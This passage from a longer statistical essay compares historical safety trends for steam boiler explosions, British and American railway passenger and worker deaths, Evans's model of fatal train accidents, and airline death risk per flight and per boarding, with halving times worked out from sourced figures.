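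An inspector could examine a boiler properly only when it was cold and empty, so the owner had to stop production. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the parliamentary committee that most clients were reluctant to do this. His company then had to cancel the policy or settle for an external examination, which could miss serious defects. *Steam Boilers*, an 1880 newspaper report, describes an explosion at Halifax of a boiler that the owners had insured since its installation in 1871. Nobody had examined its interior for more than four years, while faulty construction slowly tore it apart. The owners believed it was perfectly safe. The explosion killed the manager, four workmen and one of the owners.

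Marten's records suggest that inspection could have prevented more explosions than the committee believed. Of the 649 explosions to which he assigned a cause, he attributed 145 to worn or corroded boilers, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs and 119 to the collapse of internal tubes, generally because they were too weak. An inspector could in principle have found any of these problems, which account for 60 percent of the total. Most of the rest involved too much pressure or too little water, which depended more on the worker who tended the boiler each day. The committee decided in 1871 that inspection could prevent too few explosions to justify making it compulsory, and it feared that owners would feel less responsible if the state checked their boilers. Bryce gave much the same reason in 1895, saying that many explosions had causes no periodic inspection could have prevented.

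One way to measure the benefit of inspection would be to compare explosion rates for inspected and uninspected boilers. Bartrip describes the inspection bodies' safety records as good but gives no rates. From 1882 the Board of Trade asked on its report form who had last inspected or insured the exploded boiler, so officials could count explosions in each group. But they did not know the total number of boilers, so they could not calculate an explosion rate for the uninspected ones.

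Even with the rates, the comparison would have exaggerated the value of inspection. Hiller estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers were under independent inspection in 1870, at most 20 percent of the total and perhaps less than 10 percent. A witness told the committee that the firms that paid for inspection already looked after their boilers. If careful owners' boilers explode half as often as other people's, and only careful owners buy inspections, then inspected boilers will have half the explosion rate of the rest even if the inspectors achieve nothing.

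The insurers' decisions would have widened the gap. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but could not condemn it. The chairman of National Boiler knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after his company dropped them, sometimes with disastrous results. Any of these boilers that exploded counted against the uninspected group, although an inspector had found the fault.

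The small share of inspected boilers also limits how far inspection can explain the national improvement. If inspectors covered a fifth of boilers and those boilers were no more dangerous than average, even perfect inspection could have prevented only a fifth of explosions. But deaths per boiler fell by at least 42 percent. Inspection may have spread after 1870 and may have influenced other owners by example, but other causes must have contributed. Bartrip lists several, including mild steel, which began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and machine riveting, which became normal in the 1870s. He also suggests that better medical care saved some of the injured, which would help explain why deaths fell faster than explosions.

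### The United States

In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* predicted that accidents would become more frequent as long as steam spread and its users stayed careless. The best early count comes from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866 on the British model and had no American competitor for 17 years. Hartford recorded 170 explosions in the country in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured, according to Scientific American's 1881 article *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other type of user. Locomotives and fire engines had 18, and boats and other floating equipment had 15.

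American census-takers counted steam engines in factories, but not boilers. *Power Comparative Summary 1870 To 1900* gives 56,483 engines for 1880. There were 89 explosions in the classes that clearly belong to factories, such as woodworking, paper and flour mills, ironworks and breweries. Another 35 fall outside the listed classes, and some probably happened in factories too. The factory total is therefore between 89 and 124 explosions, or one for every 455 to 635 engines.

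This looks far worse than the British rate, which was at most about one in 2,450 boilers in 1878–85, assuming Britain had at least 100,000 boilers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one engine could draw steam from several boilers. But American factories would have needed nearly four boilers per engine to match the British rate, and they probably had far fewer. Their engines averaged only 39 horsepower in 1880, and later production figures also suggest a lower ratio. Sanborn's *Motive Power Appliances* records that American manufacturers built 40,533 boilers and 29,120 steam engines in one census year, or 1.4 boilers per engine.

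In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916), Fitch, an American insurance specialist, also believed that boilers were more dangerous in the United States. He blamed a national habit of hurrying and the rapid growth of American industry, and expected the gap to close. Sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of power companies, partly, he thought, because they were poorly cared for. But insurers measured losses in money rather than in the number of explosions, and by that measure power companies' boilers were worse than average.

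Explosions per engine probably fell during the 1880s. Hartford's magazine, The Locomotive, numbered the explosions it reported. Its *Boiler Explosions* gives number 144 to a threshing engine that blew up in Dakota on 31 October 1889. If the numbering started again each January, the year's total would have been about 173, almost the same as in 1880. Over the decade, the number of factory steam engines rose by 62 percent and their horsepower more than doubled. On that estimate, the explosion rate fell by about a third per engine and by half per horsepower. Both figures are rough, because the count includes locomotives, boats and farm engines that the census of factories left out.

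Insurers also published the number of faults they found. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, quotes Hartford's totals up to January 1888 as 799,582 boilers inspected and 93,022 dangerous defects. These totals don't show what share of boilers were dangerous, because one boiler could have several dangerous defects and could be counted again each time it was inspected. *Steam* nevertheless concludes that more than one boiler in nine was dangerous. According to Fitch, the number of dangerous defects Hartford found rose from 15,116 in 1906 to 22,077 in 1915. Without the number of boilers inspected each year, this increase could mean worse boilers, more customers or stricter inspectors.

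Severe accidents continued into the twentieth century. In 1905 a boiler explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people in Brockton, Massachusetts. In 1914–15 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its Boiler Code, which set common rules for designing and building boilers. The code's effect on the explosion rate is hard to measure because later American figures count different events.

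The modern figures come from the National Board, an organisation of American and Canadian boiler inspectors. *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) reports 2,612 incidents in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. An incident was any failure caused by faulty equipment, materials or operation, such as low water in a heating boiler, which was common. So comparing these totals with Hartford's 170 explosions would make boilers seem to have become much more dangerous.

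Injury counts are a fairer comparison. The National Board reported one injury for every 27 incidents in 1996, or about 77 injuries, compared with Hartford's count of 555 in 1880. The 1996 total also covers Canada and unheated pressure vessels, while the 1880 total includes locomotives and steamboats. If reporting was similarly complete in both years and there were at least as many boilers in 1996, the injury rate per boiler fell at least 7-fold in 116 years, a halving time of at most about 41 years.

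The National Board also tried to explain changes from one year to the next. Injuries rose by about 3 percent in 1996 while incidents fell by a fifth, and the Board concluded that incidents were becoming more destructive. But 3 percent of 75 injuries is about two people, far less than the total would be expected to vary by chance. Deaths had alternately fallen and risen since 1992, which the Board linked to a possible two-year cycle of inspections, but six yearly figures in random order would alternate about one time in six.

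## Railway deaths per passenger-mile

Railway companies sold tickets, so they could count journeys from the 1840s, long before anyone could count boilers. Records of distance traveled came later. *Railroad Passengers Carried One Mile, All Railroads for United States*, a series from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), begins in 1882 with figures from Poor's Manual of Railroads. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, had its own figures from the year ending June 1889, and NBER's *Railroad Passengers Carried One Mile for United States* reproduces them.

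According to Hansard (2001), British railway inspectors first published death rates per passenger-mile in their 1994–95 report, with figures going back to 1989. For earlier years, passenger-miles have to be calculated by multiplying the number of journeys by an average journey length.

### Britain since the 1840s

The table covers passengers who died in collisions, derailments, falls from trains and other accidents involving moving trains. The first two rows are Farr's figures, converted from journeys to miles.

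| Period | Passenger deaths per year | Passenger-miles per year (billions) | Deaths per billion passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–43 | – | – | 59 |
| 1866–68 | 35 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 1934 | 85 | 16–24 | 3.5–5.2 |
| 1996–2000 | about 23 | about 29 | 0.8 |
| 2000–09 | 9 | 25–30 | 0.3–0.4 |

The 1934 figures come from *Safe Railways* (1935), an article in New Zealand's Evening Post that summarized the British chief inspecting officer's annual report. Train accidents killed 17 passengers, or one for every 96 million journeys, which implies about 1.63 billion journeys. The table uses an assumed average journey of 10 to 15 miles.

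For 1996–2000, Hansard gives death rates but no passenger-miles. The only fatal collision or derailment on the main line in 1997–98 killed seven people at Southall, in west London. The death rate in train accidents that year was 0.24 per billion passenger-miles, so passengers must have travelled about 29 billion miles. The last row uses the count of main-line deaths in *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) and assumes 25 to 30 billion passenger-miles a year. Unlike the row above, it excludes the London Underground.

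The death rate fell fastest at the beginning, halving about every 11 years between 1840–43 and 1866–68. From then until 1934, halving took between 37 and 55 years, and from 1934 until the late 1990s it took 24 to 30 years. The decline in the middle period may have been faster than recorded, because later death counts may have been more complete than the ones Farr used.

Traffic doubled every 22 to 27 years between 1867 and 1934, faster than the death rate per passenger-mile halved, so yearly passenger deaths rose from 35 to 85. These figures slightly overstate the growth, because Farr's cover England and Wales and the later ones include Scotland. After 1934 traffic grew much more slowly, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 over six decades, and deaths fell to about 23 a year.

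Deaths per train-mile, a second measure that needs no assumption about journey length, fell at a similar pace. In 1934 train and movement accidents killed 0.8 people per million train-miles, or about 500 per billion train-kilometres, including staff and road users but excluding trespassers and suicides. Evans's figure for 2000–09 is 52 per billion train-kilometres. The rate fell nearly tenfold in about 70 years, halving about every 22 years.

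Most of the passengers who died in 1934 were killed in accidents other than train crashes. Of those 68 passengers, 36 fell from carriages or platforms and 21 were getting on or off moving trains. Falls from moving trains still killed about 20 people a year in the 1980s, according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), a history by the Office of Rail and Road, the British regulator. An official investigation published in 1993 found badly fitted door locks, poor maintenance and a design failure. Deaths fell significantly after the industry followed its recommendations.

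### The United States since 1889

American figures are better for the decades around 1900, because the ICC collected both deaths and passenger-miles. In the table, the years up to 1909 end in June.

| Period | Passenger deaths per year | Passenger-miles per year (billions) | Deaths per billion passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 310 | 12.0 | 26 |
| 1895 | 170 | 12.4 | 14 |
| 1902 | 345 | 19.8 | 17 |
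| 1903 | 355 | 20.9 | 17 |
| 1904 | 441 | 21.9 | 20 |
| 1909 | under 265 | 29.2 | under 9.1 |
| 1990–2003 | 9.3 | 8–16 | 0.6–1.2 |

The death counts for 1902 and 1903 come from Hopkins and Bond's *Scientific American Reference Book*, and those for 1895, 1904 and 1909 from Webb's *The Economics of Railroad Construction*. The passenger-miles for 1895, 1902 and 1909 come from Barger's *The Transportation Industries, 1889-1946* (1951). Barger raised the ICC's early totals by up to 3 percent to allow for railroads that had not reported.

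The rate in 1900 was probably between 14 and 20 deaths per billion passenger-miles, like the rates in 1895 and 1902–04. With 16.2 billion passenger-miles, that would mean roughly 230 to 320 deaths. The rate cannot have been above 27, because Webb notes that more passengers died in 1904 than in any of the previous 16 years.

Langlois and colleagues quote a much higher rate for 1900 in their steamboat paper, 0.057 deaths per million passenger-miles, or 57 per billion. At that rate, more than 900 passengers would have died that year, over twice the number in 1904. The figure may be an inverted ratio, because in 1902 there were 57 million (0.057 billion) passenger-miles for each passenger death.

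The erroneous figure of 57 deaths per billion passenger-miles would make trains in 1900 about twice as deadly as steamboat boiler explosions in the late 1850s, which killed 29 people per billion person-miles. By the ICC's figures, the death rate on trains was lower than the rate from boiler explosions alone.

Webb tried to show how small a passenger's risk was, even in 1904, with a calculation similar to Farr's. A passenger who rode without stopping at 40 miles an hour would cover 350,640 miles a year, and there was one death for every 49.7 million passenger-miles. Webb concluded that this passenger had an even chance of surviving for 142 years, but 142 years is the average time to a fatal accident at that rate. The chance of dying within 142 years is about 63 percent, and the chance of surviving falls to even after about 98 years.

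Trends based on single years are unreliable here. The rate nearly halved between 1889 and 1895, rose by almost half by 1904, and more than halved by 1909. Webb considered 1904 abnormally bad and acknowledged that the improvement by 1909 might be only a fluctuation. The pooled rate for 1902–04 is 18 deaths per billion passenger-miles, higher than the English rate in the late 1860s, although English deaths were probably reported less completely.

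*Railroad Passenger Safety Data* (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, 2012) lists 130 passenger deaths from 1990 to 2003, when passenger trains ran 1.11 billion miles, or 117 deaths per billion train-miles. If the average train carried 100 to 200 passengers, the rate was 0.6 to 1.2 deaths per billion passenger-miles. Nearly half of the deaths happened in 1993, and without that year the range would be about 0.35 to 0.7. The Rail Passengers Association, an advocacy group, put the rate at 0.43 in 2025.

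The American rate halved about every 19 to 24 years from 1902–04 to 1990–2003, similar to the British pace after 1934, but passenger-miles followed a very different path. They doubled about every 15 years from 1890 to 1920, when they reached 47.4 billion, then fell to 16.4 billion by 1933. The Second World War raised them to a peak of 95.7 billion in 1944, but by the 1990s Americans travelled fewer miles by train than in 1903. Passenger deaths fell from about 380 a year to 9, partly because people travelled less by train.

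### Railway workers

Around 1900, American railroads killed about ten times as many workers as passengers. Hopkins and Bond give 3,606 worker deaths and 355 passenger deaths for 1903. A rate per passenger-mile leaves out the worker deaths. Passenger-miles would also be a poor measure of workers' exposure, since many worked on freight trains. Worker death rates are usually calculated per year of employment.

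The table's comparison of British and American workers comes from the economic historian Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, except for the row on other causes, which is the total for trainmen minus coupling and braking deaths. "Braking" covers falls from cars and collisions with overhead obstructions.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers per year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
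|---|---|---|---|
| All British railway workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All American railroad workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American trainmen, other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| American trainmen, total | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Aldrich explains the difference between the countries mainly by geography and wages. Long distances and a sparse population made American railroads chiefly freight carriers, and freight work was more dangerous because men stepped between moving cars to couple them and rode on the cars to work the brakes. Because traffic was light and labour was expensive, companies also built their lines cheaply and installed few signals, which led to many derailments and collisions.

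Two inventions of the 1880s addressed the dangers of freight work. George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains in about 1887, and Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler. Railroads began to adopt both because they also raised productivity, and the Safety Appliance Act of 1893 made them compulsory. Aldrich writes that the risks to trainmen had fallen dramatically by 1900.

Between 1889 and 1901, deaths per trainman fell by 55 percent for coupling and 38 percent for braking, the two risks the safety equipment was meant to reduce. But deaths from other causes rose by more than a quarter, so the total fell by only 14 percent. Among all railroad workers, even this gain had disappeared by 1903, when one in 364 died, or 2.75 per thousand. Coupling deaths also rose, from 167 in 1902 to 281 in 1903.

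Aldrich dates the steady decline in railroad workers' death rates to the years after 1910. A federal law of 1908 had made it easier for workers' families to win compensation, and raised the company's cost for a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

ORR reports that 788 workers were killed on British railways in 1874, 28 in 1983 and 4 in 2014–15. These counts can't be converted to rates without the number of workers in each year. In *Promising stats in this year's AHSR*, Greg Morse of the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, reports no workforce deaths in 2023–24, the first such year since 2015–16.

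### Evans's model of fatal train accidents

Train crashes in Britain are now too rare for yearly death counts to show whether the danger is changing. Andrew Evans, a transport statistician at Imperial College London, therefore estimates how often fatal accidents happen separately from how many people they kill. He introduced the method in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (Evans, 2000) and has updated it regularly. The update for the end of 2019 is *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020).

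The model covers fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, in which a train hits the buffers at the end of a line. It assumes that these accidents happen at random and independently of one another, at an average rate that changes by a constant percentage each year:

expected accidents in period t = α × k × e^(βt)

Here k is the number of train-kilometres in the period, α sets the overall level of risk, and β is the yearly change in the accident rate. The number of accidents varies around the expected number according to the Poisson distribution, the standard description of random, independent events. Evans chooses the α and β that best fit the record, then multiplies the expected number of accidents by the average number of deaths per accident.

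The record from 1967 to 2019 has 81 fatal accidents with 321 deaths. The table combines Evans's five-year periods into decades.

| Years | Train-kilometres (billions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–76 | 4.43 | 39 | 8.8 |
| 1977–86 | 4.12 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 1987–96 | 4.28 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 1997–2006 | 5.08 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2007–16 | 5.64 | 1 | 0.2 |
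| 2017–19 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |

Evans estimates that the accident rate fell by 7.4 percent a year, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. At that pace, the rate halved about every 9 years, though the halving time could plausibly be 8 to 12 years. Train-kilometres per year grew by only about a third between 1967–71 and 2019, so the number of accidents fell almost as fast as the rate.

The fitted rate for 2019 is 0.289 accidents per billion train-kilometres. Trains ran 0.603 billion kilometres that year, which gives an expected 0.17 accidents, or one about every six years. At an average of 3.96 deaths each, the expected toll is 0.69 deaths a year.

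The average of 3.96 deaths per accident covers a wide range. In 37 of the 81 accidents only one person died, while Hither Green in 1967, Clapham Junction in 1988 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999 together killed 115 people. Crashes became much rarer, but Evans found no significant trend in deaths per accident, so he uses the average for the whole period.

A constant percentage decline fits the whole record well, although the accident rate hardly changed between 1977 and 1991. On this trend, about three fatal accidents would be expected between 2008 and 2019, but there were none. If the trend were exactly right, the chance of having none would be about one in twenty, so the rate may have fallen faster than this trend.

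Two fatal accidents since then have made the trend look more realistic. A train crashed at Carmont in Scotland in 2020, and RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* describes a collision between two passenger trains at Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, which killed one passenger. If the trend had continued and traffic had stayed at its 2019 level, the expected number of fatal accidents for 2020–24 would have been 0.7, with about a one-in-six chance of two or more. For 2008–24 as a whole, the trend gives about 3.8 accidents, whereas two occurred.

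The estimated trend also depends on when the data end. Using accidents from 1967 to 2003, Evans had found a decline of 5.5 percent a year, which would halve the rate in nearly 13 years. The later estimate shows a faster decline mainly because the years added after 2003 include only one fatal accident.

RSSB's separate model of the same danger uses expert judgement and data on precursors (smaller failures that can lead to an accident) to estimate the chances and consequences of about 130 kinds of accidental event. Its estimate for 2016 was 2.3 deaths a year in collisions, derailments and overruns, compared with Evans's 0.9. Both models show a decline since 2001, but RSSB's has always given the higher figure. The estimates differ so much because there are now so few crashes from which to measure the rate directly.

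Crashes are also becoming rarer elsewhere in Europe. They declined by 5.6 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, halving about every 12 years, according to a summary of Evans's European work by PACTS, a British transport-safety group. The estimated European rate in 2019 was 0.85 fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres, about three times the British rate.

Train-kilometres are a sensible measure of exposure to crashes, but rates based on them understate the improvement for passengers if trains become fuller. According to ORR, main-line journeys rose from 769 million in 1992–93 to 1.66 billion in 2014–15, while train-kilometres rose by little more than a third over roughly the same period. The average train therefore carried more people, and a passenger's risk of dying in a crash fell faster than the rate per train-kilometre.

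Three technical changes did much to make crashes rarer or easier to survive. Block signalling kept trains apart by allowing only one at a time into each section of track. Continuous brakes worked on every carriage at once, so a driver could stop a train in a much shorter distance. Steel carriages replaced wooden ones, which tended to break up and burn in a collision.

Later equipment acted when drivers made mistakes. Automatic train protection, which stops or slows a train if its driver misses a red signal or goes too fast, could have prevented 32 of the 81 accidents in Evans's data. Britain installed a simpler version, the Train Protection and Warning System. When Evans first allowed for it, his estimate for 2003 fell from 4.1 deaths a year to 2.5.

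### How the rate depends on who is counted

Passengers made up a small share of railway deaths even when train travel was much more dangerous than it is now. Of the 10,046 people who died on American railroads in the year to June 1904, 441 were passengers, 3,632 were workers and 5,105 were trespassers, a category that included suicides. According to the publisher's description of *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010), the total reached nearly 12,000 in 1907, and railroads had become the largest cause of violent death in the country.

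The same is true of modern railways. Evans's 2013 review gives death rates for the United States, the European Union and Britain. The table's first four rows each cover a different group of people. The last row counts deaths in collisions and derailments away from level crossings, whoever the victims were, so it overlaps with the other rows.

| Deaths per billion train-kilometres | United States, 2000–09 | European Union, 2006–09 | Britain, 2000–09 |
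|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 5.8 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Staff | 22.0 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Other people, except trespassers | 300.0 | 112.1 | 25.9 |
| Trespassers | 397.6 | 215.6 | 85.8 |
| Anyone, in collisions and derailments | 10.6 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

In the early 2000s, the American railway death rate from collisions and derailments was more than twice the British rate, and the rate for all accidental deaths was about five times as high. Counting only passenger deaths per train-kilometre makes American railways look three times as safe as British ones, because freight trains, which carry no passengers, ran 88 percent of American train-kilometres.

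Much of that difference comes from level crossings, where roads cross the track. Excluding trespassers, crossings accounted for 89 percent of railway deaths in the United States and 39 percent in Britain. Both countries had about 1.4 or 1.5 deaths a year per thousand crossings, but the United States had nearly three times as many crossings per kilometre of route.

The speed of improvement also differs between kinds of accident. In Britain from 1967 to 2019, the rate of train crashes halved about every 9 years, and the rate of collisions between trains and road vehicles halved about every 18. The rate of fatal accidents to individuals, such as a fall from a train or a worker's death on the track, halved about every 15 years between 1967 and 2003. Evans expected collisions with road vehicles to kill 2.2 people a year in 2019, more than three times as many as crashes involving only trains. That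 figure leaves out pedestrians and cyclists at level crossings, five of whom died in 2018–19.

Britain has no consistent long-term series for trespasser deaths, because officials changed how they separated accidents from suicides. They once recorded a suicide only when a coroner had reached that verdict, and counted uncertain cases as accidental trespasser deaths. RSSB later began to classify suspected suicides as suicides without waiting for a verdict. The combined total of suicides and accidental trespasser deaths stayed at about 260 a year, but the share recorded as accidental fell from 49 percent in the 1990s to about 18 percent in the 2000s. Recorded accidental deaths therefore fell by more than 60 percent.

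## Airline deaths per flight

Airlines record every flight and every passenger who boards, so the usage figures behind their accident rates are more reliable than those for boilers or early railways. Choosing the unit of use is harder. Aircraft manufacturers and international bodies mostly publish fatal accidents per million departures. Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician who compared eight measures of airline safety in 2007, now prefers deaths per boarding. Deaths per passenger-mile allow comparisons between planes, trains and cars.

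### Three ways to measure one crash

Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year, half with 50 passengers and half with 250, for a total of 150 million boardings. One of its planes crashes. The table gives the airline's rates for three versions of that crash, first if every flight covers 500 miles and then if every flight covers 1,500.

| Version of the crash | Fatal accidents per million departures | Deaths per boarding | Deaths per billion passenger-miles (500-mile flights) | Deaths per billion passenger-miles (1,500-mile flights) |
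|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plane, all 50 die | 1 | 1 in 3 million | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Large plane, all 250 die | 1 | 1 in 600,000 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Large plane, 50 of 250 die | 1 | 1 in 3 million | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The rate per departure is the same in every row, although five times as many passengers die in the second as in the others. The rate per boarding rises with the number of deaths. Tripling flight length changes only the rate per passenger-mile, which falls by two-thirds.

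Flights have grown longer. Boeing publishes running totals of flight-hours and departures since 1959, and the Flight Safety Foundation quoted the totals up to 2014. These figures imply that the average flight lasted 1.8 hours up to 2014 and 2.3 hours from 2015 to 2025. Even if the risk per flight had not changed, the risk per hour would have fallen by about a fifth.

The fatal accident rate per departure is easy to calculate for one airline or aircraft type, and it does not depend on how many people were aboard. But it counts all fatal accidents equally, including a death after exposure to jet blast. Of the 645 fatal accidents that Boeing lists for commercial jets from 1959 to 2025, 97 caused no substantial damage to the plane.

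Barnett (2018) explained in *Airline Safety* why he avoided using deaths per boarding for most of his career. A Boeing 737 that flies into a mountain reveals the same danger whether it is full or a third full, but the death toll is 150 in one case and 50 in the other. He therefore used the death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die. Under this measure, a crash that kills 50 of the 250 people aboard counts as a fifth of a crash that kills everyone. IATA publishes almost the same quantity, which it calls "fatality risk".

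Barnett switched to deaths per boarding because passengers are not spread evenly over flights. In 2008–17, flights with deaths carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights, so the risk per flight overstated the average passenger's risk. In rich countries, the risk was one in 21.6 million per flight but one in 28.8 million per boarding. Barnett also likes that deaths per boarding has a plain meaning, the fraction of passengers who died, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). However, a few large crashes dominate the total, so he considers significance tests on the number of deaths almost useless.

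### Deaths per boarding since 1968

Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published the latest version of the worldwide series in 2024. The risks in the table come from MIT's *Study* (2024), a summary of their paper. The halving times are measured from the midpoint of one period to the midpoint of the next.

| Period | Boardings per death | Fall in risk since previous period | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
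| 1968–77 | 350,000 | – | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1-fold | 9 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7-fold | 13 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1-fold | 9 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9-fold | 6 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7-fold | 9 |

The risk fell 39-fold over the whole series, or 5.3 halvings. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 47.5 years apart, so the risk halved about every 9 years, a decline of about 7 percent a year. Barnett describes the risk as halving every decade and compares this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Halving every ten years would have reduced the risk only 27-fold.

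The pace of decline in deaths per flight varied by a factor of two. It was slowest in the years before 1997, when the White House commission complained of a flat accident rate, and fastest between 1998–2007 and 2008–17. Some of this variation is probably chance, since deaths vary widely from year to year. MIT News gives 12 for 2017 and 473 for 2018. Sources differ even on the total for 2017, a year with few deaths. Barnett's slides give seven, while Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, gives eight.

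In an independent series, Paul Hayes, director of safety and insurance at the aviation data company Cirium, puts the risk at one death per 1.8 million passengers in the 1990s, 3.5 million in 2000–09, 12.9 million in 2010–19 and 27 million in 2020–24. The risk halved about every 7 years, compared with about every 8 years in Barnett's series from 1988–97 to 2018–22. Part of the difference is that Cirium's last period leaves out the deadly year of 2018.

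For rich countries, the record goes back further. Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*, puts the risk of death per flight at one in 400,000 for 1960–69, one in 1 million for the 1970s, one in 4 million for the 1980s, one in 6 million for the 1990s, one in 10 million for 2000–07 and one in 25 million for 2008–14. The risk fell more than 60-fold, halving every 8 years or slightly less on average.

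Whether planes are safer than trains depends on whether deaths are counted per mile or per journey. An average flight of 2.3 hours probably covers about 1,000 miles, so one death in 13.7 million boardings is about 0.07 deaths per billion passenger-miles. British trains had 0.3 to 0.4 in 2000–09, about five times the airline rate. But those trains carried at least 85 million passengers for each death, so a train journey was at least six times safer than a flight. The comparison favours the trains because it sets one country's railways against the whole world's airlines.

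### Differences between countries

Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by their safety records. The first contains the United States, the European Union, several other European countries, Australia, Canada, China, Israel, Japan and New Zealand. The second has 20 members, including Brazil, India, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The third is the rest of the world.

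In 2018–22, the risk of death was about one in 80 million boardings in each of the first two groups and about one in 2.2 million in the third, 36.5 times the risk in the first. The worldwide average was one in 13.7 million, which implies that the third group had about 14 percent of the boardings and 85 percent of the deaths. The 153 deaths in the first two groups were the other 15 percent, so the world total was about 1,000.

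The figure of one in 80 million depends heavily on a few crashes. Of the 153 passengers who died, 123 were on a China Eastern plane that crashed in 2022, and the remaining 30 died in six other accidents. Barnett had earlier moved China into the safest group because it had only one death in 79.6 million boardings in 2008–17. Sorting countries by past results tends to exaggerate the differences between them, because some of the best performers were partly lucky.

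The second group's record has already worsened. A crash involving Jeju Air, a South Korean airline, killed 175 passengers in December 2024, and the Air India crash of June 2025 killed 241 people on board. Together, the two crashes killed well over twice as many people as died in the two safer groups in 2018–22.

Poorer countries have improved less steadily. Between 2000–07 and 2008–14, the death risk per flight in the least developed group rose from one in 800,000 to one in 700,000. The risk per boarding later fell from one in 1.2 million in 2008–17 to about one in 2.2 million in 2018–22. The groups may not contain exactly the same countries.

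### Deliberate attacks and Covid-19

Barnett's series includes deaths from deliberate attacks on aviation, even those inside airport terminals. Boeing and Airbus exclude sabotage, terrorism and military action, so the passengers who died on the four airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001 belong in Barnett's figure for 1998–2007 but not in Boeing's. Barnett's approach is better for estimating a traveller's chance of surviving a journey, and Boeing's for judging whether planes and pilots have become safer.

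Barnett and Reig Torra excluded Covid-19 deaths from the series and estimated them separately. They attribute about 4,760 deaths worldwide to infections on planes between March 2020 and December 2022, nearly five times the number of passengers who died in accidents and attacks in 2018–22. For the United States alone, they estimate about 1,200 deaths between June 2020 and February 2021, before vaccines were widely available.

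Most of the American victims caught the virus from passengers and had not flown themselves, so they would not count as passenger deaths even in a series that included disease. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how easily the virus spread on board, whereas the accident series uses counts of known deaths.

### The early jets and the propeller era

Boeing's yearly rates begin in 1959, usually considered the start of the jet age. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* reports more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 5 in 1969, so the rate halved in less than four years on average. The 1959 figure is unreliable because few jets were flying. At that rate, 100,000 departures would produce only three or four accidents.

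The later decline was slower. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in 2016–25, and its totals imply roughly 285 million departures, or 0.11 fatal accidents per million. The rate has fallen by at most 46-fold since 1969, with a halving time of at least nine years. This halving time is close to Barnett's, although he uses a different unit. The decline has recently been a little faster. In Boeing's data, the rate fell 60 percent between 2006–15 and 2016–25, which corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 years.

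Werfelman also says the fatal accident rate fell 65 percent between 1975 and 2024, but that figure is far too low. She pairs it with a 23 percent rise in departures, though jet flights roughly quadrupled over those years. Both percentages almost certainly compare the two most recent decades.

Newer types of jet have lower accident rates. Airbus divides jets into four generations by technology and calculates a ten-year average fatal accident rate for each. In 2025 the average was 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for the third generation, which entered service from 1980, and 0.04 for the fourth, which entered service from 1988. The last averages for the first and second generations were 2.45 and 1.11. But the older jets flew mostly in earlier decades, with the training and air traffic control of the time, so better design can't explain the whole difference.

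Neither manufacturer's series covers the propeller airliners that came before jets. Werfelman gives no accident rate for the early years after the Second World War, but writes that accidents with several deaths were frequent then and that their number soon declined as airlines adopted wartime advances such as pressurised cabins and radar.

Modern turboprops, in which a turbine engine drives a propeller, still have more accidents per flight than jets. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives them a fatality risk of 0.77 per million flights in 2021–25, compared with 0.04 for jets. Some of this gap arises because airlines outside IATA's safety audit programme, which have higher accident rates overall, mainly fly turboprops.

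### Growth in flights and passengers

Airbus gives the number of jet flights at ten-year intervals.

| Year | Jet flights (millions) | Growth over ten years | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 1975 | 8.3 | 4.6-fold | 5 |
| 1985 | 11.2 | 1.3-fold | 23 |
| 1995 | 15.8 | 1.4-fold | 20 |
| 2005 | 23 | 1.5-fold | 18 |
| 2015 | 30.7 | 1.3-fold | 24 |
| 2025 | 35.2 | 1.1-fold | 51 |

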